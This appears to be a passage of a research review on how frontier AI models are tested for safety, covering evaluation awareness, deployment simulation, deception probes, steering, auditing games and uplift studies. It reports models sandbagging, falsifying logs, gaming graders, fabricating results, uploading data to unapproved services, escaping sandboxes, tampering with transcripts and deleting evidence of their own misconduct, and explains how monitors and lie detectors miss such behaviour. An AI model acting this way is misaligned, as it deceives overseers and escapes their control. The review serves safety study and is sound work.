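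Testers can also vary what the model believes about its grader. OpenAI used synthetic documents to teach a model either that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, or the reverse. The model then took a coding test in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. How honestly it behaved depended on what it believed the grader rewarded. An honest result on such a test is therefore evidence of both the model's honesty and its beliefs about how it is graded.

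A model that recognises the experiment doesn't always try to please the grader, though. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) counted how often a model recognised a prompt as a test of its preferences and then chose against the grader's stated wishes. It reports that this was rare in the o3 family and markedly more common in GPT-5.5, but only when the information about the grader's wishes was in the user's prompt.

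With paired prompts, a small change in wording can alter more than the tester intended. During o3's training, reasoning about being evaluated increased significantly in the version of Sandbagging QA that rewarded a low score, but not in the paired version. A difference in scores between the two could therefore come from the incentive, from the model's greater suspicion that it was being tested, or from both.

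Propensity can also inflate a capability score. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR tried to estimate how long a task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. METR got about 11.3 hours when it counted rule-breaking runs as failures and over 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It considered neither figure a robust measurement.

### Comparing tests with real use

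The most direct way to check a test is to see whether it predicts how a model behaves outside it. In deployment simulation, researchers take real conversations that users had with an earlier model and have the new model write the next response. They count the bad responses to estimate how often users will see them after release.

OpenAI used this method on GPT-5.6 Sol. In about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI's own employees, the model did something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. This rate was far higher than GPT-5.5's. Two of OpenAI's examples, reported by Transformer, are making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved services.

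Some evidence suggests that these forecasts are accurate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) examines types of misbehaviour whose frequency in real use changed by at least half from one model to the next. Simulation predicted the new rate better than the previous model's record did in 8 of 11 cases, and better than a set of deliberately difficult prompts did in all 4 cases where the researchers could compare them. The numbers are small, but they favour simulation where companies most need a forecast, which is when the rate of misbehaviour changes.

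The method is much weaker for rare events. If a model misbehaves in 0.251% of tasks, the chance of seeing at least one case in *n* independent tasks is:

1 − (1 − 0.00251)ⁿ

If a model does something once in 400 tasks, the chance of seeing it at least once reaches 95% after about 1,200 tasks, which a large company can easily run. If it happens once in a million tasks, the same chance takes about three million tasks, and someone still has to find the bad transcript among them. A staged scenario puts the model in the rare situation every time, but is less realistic.

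Ordinary use can also reveal problems that nobody thought to test for. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, quotes OpenAI's account of an internal model built to work on its own for long periods. During limited, monitored use, staff saw unwanted behaviour that the company's existing evaluations had not captured. They paused access and wrote new tests based on it. OpenAI says that the model's improvement on those tests led to safer behaviour in production. The company also strengthened the model's other safeguards at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of the safer behaviour the tests predicted.

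Outside researchers usually can't make these comparisons because they don't have the logs. The obvious substitute is WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users agreed to share. OpenAI points out that people may not have shared their more sensitive conversations, and that how people use AI has changed a lot in the past few years. Old public chats may therefore miss the failures that matter now.

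### How often models recognise a test

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model mentions a test in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. This method misses any suspicion the model doesn't write down, so the true rate may be higher.

In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models, trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about written rules against deception. They then tested the models for "covert actions", such as lying, breaking rules or sandbagging, in 26 kinds of test with more than 180 environments. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure*, the rate of covert actions fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

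The training also made the models mention more explicitly that they might be in a test. When the researchers removed these mentions from the chains of thought, covert actions increased, and when they added some, covert actions decreased. The models may therefore have improved at least partly because they thought they were being tested. This is better evidence than a correlation, since the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

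Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI investigated when o3 acquired this habit by examining a period of training that was meant to improve its capabilities and came before any safety training. Over that period, the share of samples in which o3 wrote that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend) rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such tests. The share stayed at zero on capability tests.

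They also found a wider change, which they call metagaming. A model metagames when it reasons about grading or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, such as whether hidden tests will run on its code. It can do this without deciding whether it is in a test or in real use, and without being right about what the grader wants. Metagaming increased on both alignment and capability tests, even in an environment where the amount of reasoning stayed about the same.

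Later safety training did not have a consistent effect on metagaming, as a comparison of the released o3 with the version from late in capability training shows:

| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming after | Misaligned actions before | Misaligned actions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% | 58.3% | Not given | Not given |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
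| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the apparent success in the last row means the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had merely stopped writing down its metagaming. In Sandbagging QA, the model reasoned more about grading and also misbehaved more, so awareness of being tested was not a reliable sign of good behaviour.

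All this reasoning is much rarer outside tests. Human reviewers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and in about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in a sample from the public product. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* gives a more direct comparison. Models metagamed in 62% and 76% of samples in two groups of traditional alignment tests, compared with 0.12% in real use. They explicitly reasoned that they were in an alignment test 1.2% to 26.8% of the time in those tests, compared with 0.018% in real use. Rates in simulated deployments were much closer to those in real use.

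Anthropic faces the same problem with its newest models. When it released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model with different safeguards, it reported that they voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. The company said this made their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Mythos 5.2 escaped far less often than Mythos 5 did in the sandbox tests. It may be better behaved, but the result is weaker evidence of that because the model may have suspected it was being tested.

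### Does awareness make the tests worthless?

Some researchers think that models' ability to recognise tests severely weakens those tests. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that if models often know when they are being audited and can strategically conceal their misalignment, testers should not expect to catch even a coherently misaligned model. *Calibrating alignment evals* makes a similar case, citing researcher Igor Ivanov's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation in over 80% of transcripts and almost never misbehaved. Misbehaviour reappeared once that awareness was gone. Researchers can suppress awareness by editing a model's reasoning or changing its internal activity.

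How much this matters depends on two differences, which a simple model makes explicit. Suppose that a test and real use involve the same tasks, and that a model's behaviour depends only on whether it suspects a test. Then:

test rate − real rate = (S₁ − S₂) × (M₁ − M₂)

S₁ is how often the model suspects a test when it is in one, and S₂ is how often it suspects one in real use. M₁ is how often it misbehaves when it suspects a test, and M₂ is how often it misbehaves when it does not suspect one.

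A hypothetical model suspects that it is being tested in 80% of tests and 5% of real tasks. It misbehaves 2% of the time when suspicious and 20% when not. It will therefore misbehave in 5.6% of tests and 19.1% of real tasks, so its real rate is more than three times the measured one. If more realistic tests reduce suspicion to 20%, the measured rate rises to 16.4%, which is fairly close to the real rate. The error disappears if the model is equally suspicious in tests and real use. Ivanov likewise says that models that expect evaluations all the time are not so bad, as long as they can't tell a test from real use.

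A study published on 3 November 2026 by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen contradicts the objection's assumption that suspicion makes a model behave better. They compared six models' results on a safety test called "Respect warnings" with the models' behaviour in similar situations from anonymised Codex logs. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models voiced suspicion in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

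The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to explain much of this gap. They respected the warnings in 46.1% of attempts overall, and in 61.3% when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings. The rate fell to 22.8% when they took it for a test of resistance to prompt injection, presumably because they treated the warning as a planted instruction. Hsu and Arnesen caution that the test cases only approximately match real cases, and that six models is a small sample.

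The result is evidence against the claim that models always look better than they are when they recognise a test. The test is still inaccurate, since an error of up to 37 points is large in either direction. The result also covers only everyday conduct, where the models had no evident reason to hide anything. Redwood Research worries about models that do have something to hide, which might behave quite differently.

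For common behaviour, comparison with real use is still the best answer to the objection, because it lets a company measure the error and correct for it. More realistic tests also help. Anthropic now bases some of its scenarios on real internal transcripts and runs them on realistic infrastructure, and Ivanov says he has made alignment tests that are indistinguishable from production data. But Infobae reports OpenAI's warning that a setting that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that models can recognise even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results.

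Neither reply works well for a rare, catastrophic act, because there may be no real cases to compare with and a realistic staging is difficult to build. Anthropic therefore doesn't rely on behavioural tests alone. Its *Risk Report* (2026) gives four grounds for the claim that its models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed: the assessment of the models' alignment, experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and an examination of how the company trained the models in question. The report also lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

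Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model can evade detection and using the result to decide how far to trust a clean assessment. Anthropic does something like this. Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше* reports that Mythos 5.2 showed stronger covert abilities than earlier Claude models in several tests, particularly when its reasoning was hidden from oversight, but that Anthropic considered the absolute level low enough to support its argument. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* adds that the company accepted that these abilities weakened some of its claims, but held that its conclusions had more support than they needed. However, a low score for covert ability is itself a rule-out result, and a model could also get one by underperforming on purpose.

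## Activation probes and other readings of a model's internals

Readings of a model's activations can help when its behaviour in a test may be deceptive. They don't depend on the model's answers, and developers don't usually train the activations to look harmless. The difficulty is working out what the activations mean.

### How a linear probe works

Suppose a tester wants to detect lies and has labelled a few thousand responses as honest or dishonest. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and the tester records the activations at one layer. This gives a vector h for each token, a list of several thousand numbers.

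A linear probe has one weight for each number in the list. It multiplies each number by its weight, adds up the products, adds a constant b and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here w is the list of weights, and w·h is the sum of each weight multiplied by its corresponding activation. For an invented model with only two activations, if h = (1.5, 0.5), w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5, the total is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2, and the score is about 0.88.

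Training adjusts w and b until the labelled lies get high scores and the honest responses get low ones. A simpler method sets w to the average activation for lies minus the average for honest responses. In both cases, w is a direction in activation space, and the score depends on how far h extends along it. Testers usually average the scores over all the tokens in a response.

The tester then chooses a cut-off above which a score counts as an alarm. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) used 0.5 in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*. In *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) set the cut-off so that 1% of responses to ordinary requests would trigger an alarm. An error in setting the cut-off can greatly change the result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) reported that their deception probe caught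 at least 96% of deceptive responses with 1% false alarms. Cooney and colleagues found a fault in the released code that set the cut-off, and correcting it lowered the figure to 73.2%.

The last step is to test the probe on new data, preferably data that differs from the training set in some important way. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao did this for reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve. They fine-tuned two versions of each of three small open models, one on ordinary instructions and the other on examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier to tell the two versions' activations apart, then tested it on versions whose training data contained 5% to 90% hacking examples.

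The scores generally rose with the share of hacking examples. The researchers also compared the alarms with GPT-4o's judgements of the same answers. On the mixed versions, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier, ranged from 0.76 to 0.95, a good result for models the classifier had never seen. But the training labels recorded which version had produced the text, not whether it contained a hack, so the classifier may partly be detecting traces of the fine-tuning.

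### Lies on instruction and lies from training

According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), deception probes are normally trained on pairs in which a model makes the same statement, once when instructed to be honest and once when instructed to deceive. Such instructed lies are easy to collect, but the lies that matter for safety would come from a model that had acquired a hidden aim in training. A probe that detects instructed lies may miss these.

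Cooney and colleagues tested both kinds. For the instructed lies, they took trivia questions that a model had answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then told it to be honest or to lie. They collected about 5,000 responses using 128 prompts, and repeated the test on 31 open-weight models. Detection was generally better in more capable models.

For the trained lies, the researchers fine-tuned 13 models to have a hidden behaviour and deny it. One of these models treats every user as a woman. It uses the feminine form of the verb when translating a sentence about the user's trip to the bakery into French, but replies that it has no information when asked whether the user is male or female. The researchers kept only the responses where the chain of thought showed that the model held the belief it was denying.

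The metric was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest responses it does not flag. Random guessing gives 0.5.

| Detector | What it reads | Instructed lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | Activations during the response | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | Activations as the model answers the question "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
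| Unrelated questions | The model's yes or no probabilities on 50 other questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The Apollo probe, which follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, was almost useless on the trained lies at its chosen cut-off. It still scored a randomly chosen trained lie above a randomly chosen honest response about 75% of the time, compared with 91% for instructed lies, so part of the problem was that the cut-off, chosen on ordinary text, was wrong for these models.

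The researchers also gave the models the secret about the user's gender in a prompt, without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe was near chance on this version too, so it seems to fail to detect this kind of lie whether the model learns the secret from fine-tuning or from a prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the fine-tuned models.

A language model that read the full transcripts, including the chain of thought, detected trained lies better than any of these detectors, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours it because the researchers had selected responses whose reasoning revealed the lie. A model whose reasoning didn't reveal its lies would be harder to catch this way, which is when a company would most want a probe.

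Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what a model believes, such as a 95% probability that it does not believe it has a particular goal. They think detectors could still be useful as part of a wider audit, where even a signal of general misbehaviour would help. They did not train any model to evade the detectors, so a model trained to do so might evade them more successfully than these figures suggest.

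The examples needed to test a deception detector fairly are hard to obtain. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. If a developer trains a model to say that the sky is green, the model is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. It may instead have changed its belief, or it may produce the sentence by reflex. To label the lies properly, researchers would already need some way of detecting them. Cooney and colleagues examined seven families of models that other researchers had built for such tests, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

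Probes can also learn the wrong concept from their training data. A false statement can contain a negation ("The sky is not blue") or not ("The sky is green"), and *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes earlier work in which linear probes confused lying with negation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes and finds that they differ mostly in their training data, and that the training data determines how well they separate the intended concept from others that happen to appear alongside it.

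Hazardous knowledge is particularly relevant to safety frameworks. Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 lies and honest responses from four models, includes a set built from questions about hazardous subjects, where detecting a lie requires knowing what the model knows. *The Geometry of Lies* reports that of the benchmark's three probes, only the one trained on the benchmark itself detected these lies. To train a similar probe for concealed knowledge of virology, a company would already need examples of that concealment.

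### Rare cases and false alarms

A probe that catches 95% of bad transcripts and wrongly flags only 1% of good ones sounds very accurate. Suppose a company runs it on a million transcripts, of which ten are bad. The probe will catch nine or ten of them. It will also flag 1% of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000 false alarms:

share of alarms that are genuine = 9.5 / (9.5 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%

A flagged transcript therefore has about a one in a thousand chance of being bad. For half the alarms to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000. To be 95% confident that the rate was below that level, testers would need to run the probe on about 300,000 harmless transcripts without a single alarm.

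A second check with the same error rates as the first probe, but independent mistakes, would leave nine genuine alarms and about 100 false ones, which a person could read in a few days. But two probes trained on similar data will probably make many of the same mistakes. A reviewer who reads the text is a better second check because the reviewer's mistakes are likely to differ from the probe's.

A much larger share of a probe's alarms are genuine when the behaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three agentic benchmarks. If half of a million transcripts contain reward hacking, the same probe gives 475,000 genuine alarms and 5,000 false ones, so about 99% of its alarms are genuine.

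Goodfire built its probes from a direction it found by comparing average activations on simple, made-up coding examples. To check what the direction represented, the company looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests. The company says its probes work well beyond their training data and catch hacks that a language model reading the chain of thought misses.

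Those claims warrant some caution, since Goodfire sells interpretability tools. Its examples of reward hacking also include models recognising that they are in an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests, so the rate of outright cheating may be lower than the headline figures. But the case for looking beyond the text is reasonable. Goodfire points out that models involved in the attack on Hugging Face tried to tamper with their transcripts. It also mentions that Anthropic's investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts, and that a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 4.8 million false alarms.

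A company can sometimes use a probe without finding individual bad cases, by comparing how often it flags a model's transcripts on different sets of tasks. If it flags 1% of a million transcripts on one set and 3% of a million on another, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison would not reveal ten bad cases, because chance alone moves a count of 10,000 flags by about 100. Companies also run probes continuously to monitor models in use, and the same arithmetic applies there.

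### Learned features

A probe can detect only a concept that the tester has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It is a small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Researchers infer what a feature represents from the text that activates it most, and often use another model to write the description. The method can find things that nobody was looking for, but the dictionary may lack a feature for the concept that matters, and a description is only an interpretation.

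Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* used features to study how the model changed during training. The researchers compared an early snapshot with the final model on honeypots, staged scenarios that give a model an opportunity to misbehave. Some features that became more active had labels such as "fake or suspicious content" and "rationalism and AI safety", which suggests the final model was more likely to represent the scenarios as artificial. Features for harmful AI personas and for jailbreaks about misaligned AIs became less active, which Anthropic took as a sign of a real improvement in alignment. Both changes could have contributed to the final model's better behaviour.

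### Translating activations into text

Researchers can also train a language model to describe another model's activations in words. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes inserting one model's activations into a second model's input, along with a question about them. The developers train the second model on questions with known answers, such as what text came just before. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), the researchers ask such an oracle whether a model believes it is in evaluation or deployment, and they present the two options in both orders because the order could sway the answer.

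Activation oracles can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists hallucination and vagueness among the main problems. It also points out that an oracle may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that. Its answer may then be the same guess any reader of the transcript would make, which is no evidence of the model's own view.

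*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that puts a model's activations into words without needing a question about them. One model turns an activation vector h into a short description, and another turns the description back into a vector ĥ. The researchers train both to minimize the squared difference between h and ĥ, so the description has to carry information about h. The systems they evaluated recovered 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

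This method helped Anthropic explain why early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to the user as a Russian speaker well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers suspected bad training data and found examples where someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language.

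The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, the method may name a source that the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more reliable than details, and that claims that recurred at several tokens were more likely to be true. They could check this only for claims about the input text, because claims about what the model suspects can't be checked against that text.

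The researchers dealt with this problem indirectly when they checked whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They sampled 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as aware if the description of any of them referred to a test. On real coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test. The measured rate tended to fall when the researchers rewrote the prompts to be more realistic.

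This is good evidence that models can recognise tests without saying so, but it doesn't reliably show how often they do, because counting any one token out of 50 is arbitrary. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method found less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. The researchers therefore recommend using the figure to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly the model believes it is being tested.

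### Steering and evaluation awareness

Probes, features and translations all show that an activation pattern accompanies a behaviour, but not that it causes the behaviour. Steering tests for causation by changing the activations while the model runs. Researchers choose a direction v and replace the activation h with h + αv, where a positive α strengthens whatever v represents and a negative α suppresses it. Steering has no effect if α is too small, and the model writes nonsense if α is too large.

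Anthropic used steering to find out whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in tests because it recognised them. The researchers chose ten features related to fiction, simulation or suspicion. They also made four directions from pairs of prompts. For example, they took the activations for a statement that the assistant is being tested and subtracted those for a statement that it is talking to a user. They then suppressed each direction in turn.

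| Test | Voiced suspicion without steering | Misaligned actions without steering | Misaligned actions with suspicion suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

In the honeypot scenarios, suppressing any of the directions made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them made it misbehave. In one scenario, the model normally refused to delete files that would reveal its own misconduct, but with one direction suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted them. The model had not mentioned a test when it refused, so an unspoken suspicion that it was being tested may have influenced the refusal.

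As a control, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength. This had a smaller effect on the model's stated suspicion and caused no misaligned actions, so the misbehaviour probably wasn't just caused by disturbing the model. However, a direction may combine suspicion of a test with something closer to ethics, or steering may have damaged the model's reasoning. In the file-deletion case, the model didn't reason about the deletion, which Anthropic found unusual.

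Even at its worst under steering, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less on the honeypots than the older Claude Sonnet 4 did without steering (about 11%). In the sabotage test, Sonnet 4's rate was over 40%. Across 1,000 samples, four of the features predicted the behaviour of an earlier, unsteered snapshot only slightly better than chance. Anthropic concluded that the model's good behaviour depended partly on recognising tests and partly on other improvements.

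Anthropic also compared models by exaggerating the difference between them. A language model assigns a number, called a logit, to each possible next token, and a higher logit makes the token more likely. The researchers computed:

amplified logits = new model's logits + α × (new model's logits − old model's logits)

With Sonnet 4.5 as the new model and Sonnet 4 as the old one, the amplified version's outputs mentioned tests more often and earlier. In one scenario, the amplified version's output mentioned a test but Sonnet 4.5's did not. This suggests that Sonnet 4.5's output probabilities already included a tendency to raise the possibility of a test.

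Anthropic has continued this work on later models. According to the Opus 4.6 card, as quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased some misaligned behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. The company gave two possible explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real settings than in tests. Alternatively, suspecting a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse anywhere, in which case suppressing that suspicion creates a problem that would not arise in real use. For Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic reports that the model's internal representations appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour.

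Steering can also show that a direction has an unexpected effect. hugobowne's *White-Box Interpretability*, a secondary summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that steering the model towards positive emotions increased destructive actions, while steering it towards negative ones reduced them. A researcher who had read only the directions' labels would probably have guessed the opposite. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) finds that the directions that best detect deception can differ from those that control it. A company may therefore have an accurate probe for a behaviour but be unable to prevent it by steering along the same direction.

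### Searching for a hidden objective

Discovering what a model is trying to achieve is harder than finding one lie in a transcript. Researchers practise this in auditing games, in which one team trains a model to have a hidden objective and another team tries to discover it. In a game described by Marks and colleagues (2025), the model had learned about 52 invented preferences of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The preferences ranged from putting chocolate in recipes to not advising people to see a doctor. The model acted on 47 of them and concealed why. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective.

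An auditing game with human players is hard to repeat because people can't play again once they know the answer. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described AI agents that played the same game. A single agent succeeded in 13% of attempts, and a system that combined the findings of many agents succeeded in 42%. Success depended on interpretability tools and a search of the model's training data. That data included documents about the invented preferences, so the result doesn't show how well the tools would work without them.

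Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents given text descriptions of a model's activations could identify the cause of its behaviour without access to the training data. For instance, an agent might notice chocolate in a recipe and find a description that linked it to known biases in reward models. Sparse autoencoder features did not reliably help. The result also depended on the layer, since descriptions from a later layer did not mention reward models. The researchers had changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from internals, which is reasonable but favours their own method.

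*AuditBench* is broader, and its results are less encouraging. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and not to confess to it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

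| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat and automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and automated writing of the user's turns | 53.2% |
| Chat and automated prefilling of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools don't use the model's internals. They have a helper model write many varied prompts that take the audited model out of its usual role, for example by making it continue a document or write what a user might say next. The tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with stronger training against confession.

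One reason is that readings of internals can be misleading. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to misalignment they did not have, and the agents wasted time on these false leads. Another reason is that the agents didn't always know what to do with a correct clue. In a model trained to cheat on programming tests, the features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents kept asking general questions about coding. More capable agents may make better use of the same tools.

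In some cases, access to internals did make a large difference. On the easiest version of the models that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 8 with features and 14 with an activation oracle. But it succeeded in 15 with automated prefilling, so access to internals was useful but not necessary. All the main results come from versions of one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. An objective that arose by accident in ordinary training might also be harder to find than one that researchers put there on purpose.

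### The place of internals in system cards and frameworks

Anthropic's system cards give the clearest examples of a company using this evidence before a release. The Sonnet 4.5 card recommends that audits of internals become a standard part of safety testing for frontier models. The Opus 4.6 card names activation oracles, sparse autoencoder features and attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to an output. Anthropic presents these as experimental tools within the alignment assessment, and separately lists the dangerous-capability evaluations that its Responsible Scaling Policy requires.

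The thresholds that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic set for biology, and Anthropic's threshold for AI research, describe what a model can do or help someone do. None of them refers to the model's activations. A company that found a worrying activation pattern could distrust a low score and test again, but the pattern alone would not put the model over any of these thresholds.

In practice, companies mostly use readings of a model's internals to decide how much weight to give its behavioural tests. If suppressing suspicion had made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave in half of the honeypots, its clean record on them would have been nearly worthless as evidence. Misbehaviour increased only slightly, so the record kept some of its value. Outsiders have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic ran the experiments on its own models and doesn't publish their weights. Other researchers can repeat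 the methods only on open models, which may behave differently.

A company could base a threshold on a model's internals, but the number would be hard to choose. Cooney and colleagues had to train their probes separately for each model, so a score of 0.7 on one model need not mean the same as 0.7 on another. A cut-off that is right for one kind of lie can also be badly wrong for another, as when the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.52.

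## Red-teaming, expert testing and uplift studies

Static tests, paired prompts and probes mostly detect problems that testers anticipated. Someone who wants to misuse a model isn't limited to those, so companies also have people, and increasingly AI systems, search the model for problems without a fixed script.

People use "red-teaming" for at least four activities. Specialists explore what a model can do once its refusals are gone. Attackers try to get past the safeguards on the product customers will use. AI systems put a model through large numbers of conversations and tasks to see whether it behaves badly. Outside bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also do some of this testing. If a company reports only that it "red-teamed" its model for a month, readers can't tell which of these it did.

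### Expert probing

OpenAI distinguishes expert probing from red-teaming. Experts who judge a model's abilities get a helpful-only version, while red-teamers test the model with its safeguards in place. Red-teaming also produces data for building new evaluations.

OpenAI argues that experts bring judgement and real-world context that static evaluations alone may not capture. For ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it asked a panel of specialists to create their own end-to-end biology scenarios and try them on the model. The specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. They also noted where it gave real help with a step and where it gave only a summary. A fixed list of questions usually covers the steps one at a time, so it can miss a plan that fails between two steps even though the model answers both correctly.

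The panel's ratings went into the overall assessment of both products. The score for novices is the weakest part of these ratings because it is an expert's guess about other people. Unlike experts, novices often don't know what to ask next and can't recognise a wrong answer.

Cybersecurity experts rely less on guesswork because they can run an attack and see whether it works. Before classifying Astra as Critical, OpenAI found that the model could build a working attack on a computer through its web browser. The model also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user full control. These demonstrations show that the model is capable of such attacks, which an average benchmark score does not establish.

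Irregular, an outside tester, got a more modest result. Its FrontierCyber tests use current, off-the-shelf software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no known way in. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but neither model solved an elite one. The two findings are compatible, since the targets differed and the effort probably did too, but a company with only one of them might have judged the model quite differently.

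### Uplift studies

An uplift study measures how much a model helps novices, instead of relying on an expert's guess. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public laboratory study of this kind, a randomised trial from the summer of 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly gave 77 access to the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 access to the internet alone.

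Over eight weeks, the participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions. They worked on five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use. The models ran without safety classifiers, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

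Four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference that small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759). The AI group did better at growing cells, with 68.8% succeeding against 55.3%, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. A larger share of the AI group also completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Pooling the tasks afterwards, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

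Too few people finished in either group for this trial to prove that the models gave novices no uplift. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models that cut a novice's chance of success to about a quarter and with models that more than double it. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% and 40.4%. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By a standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as they had.

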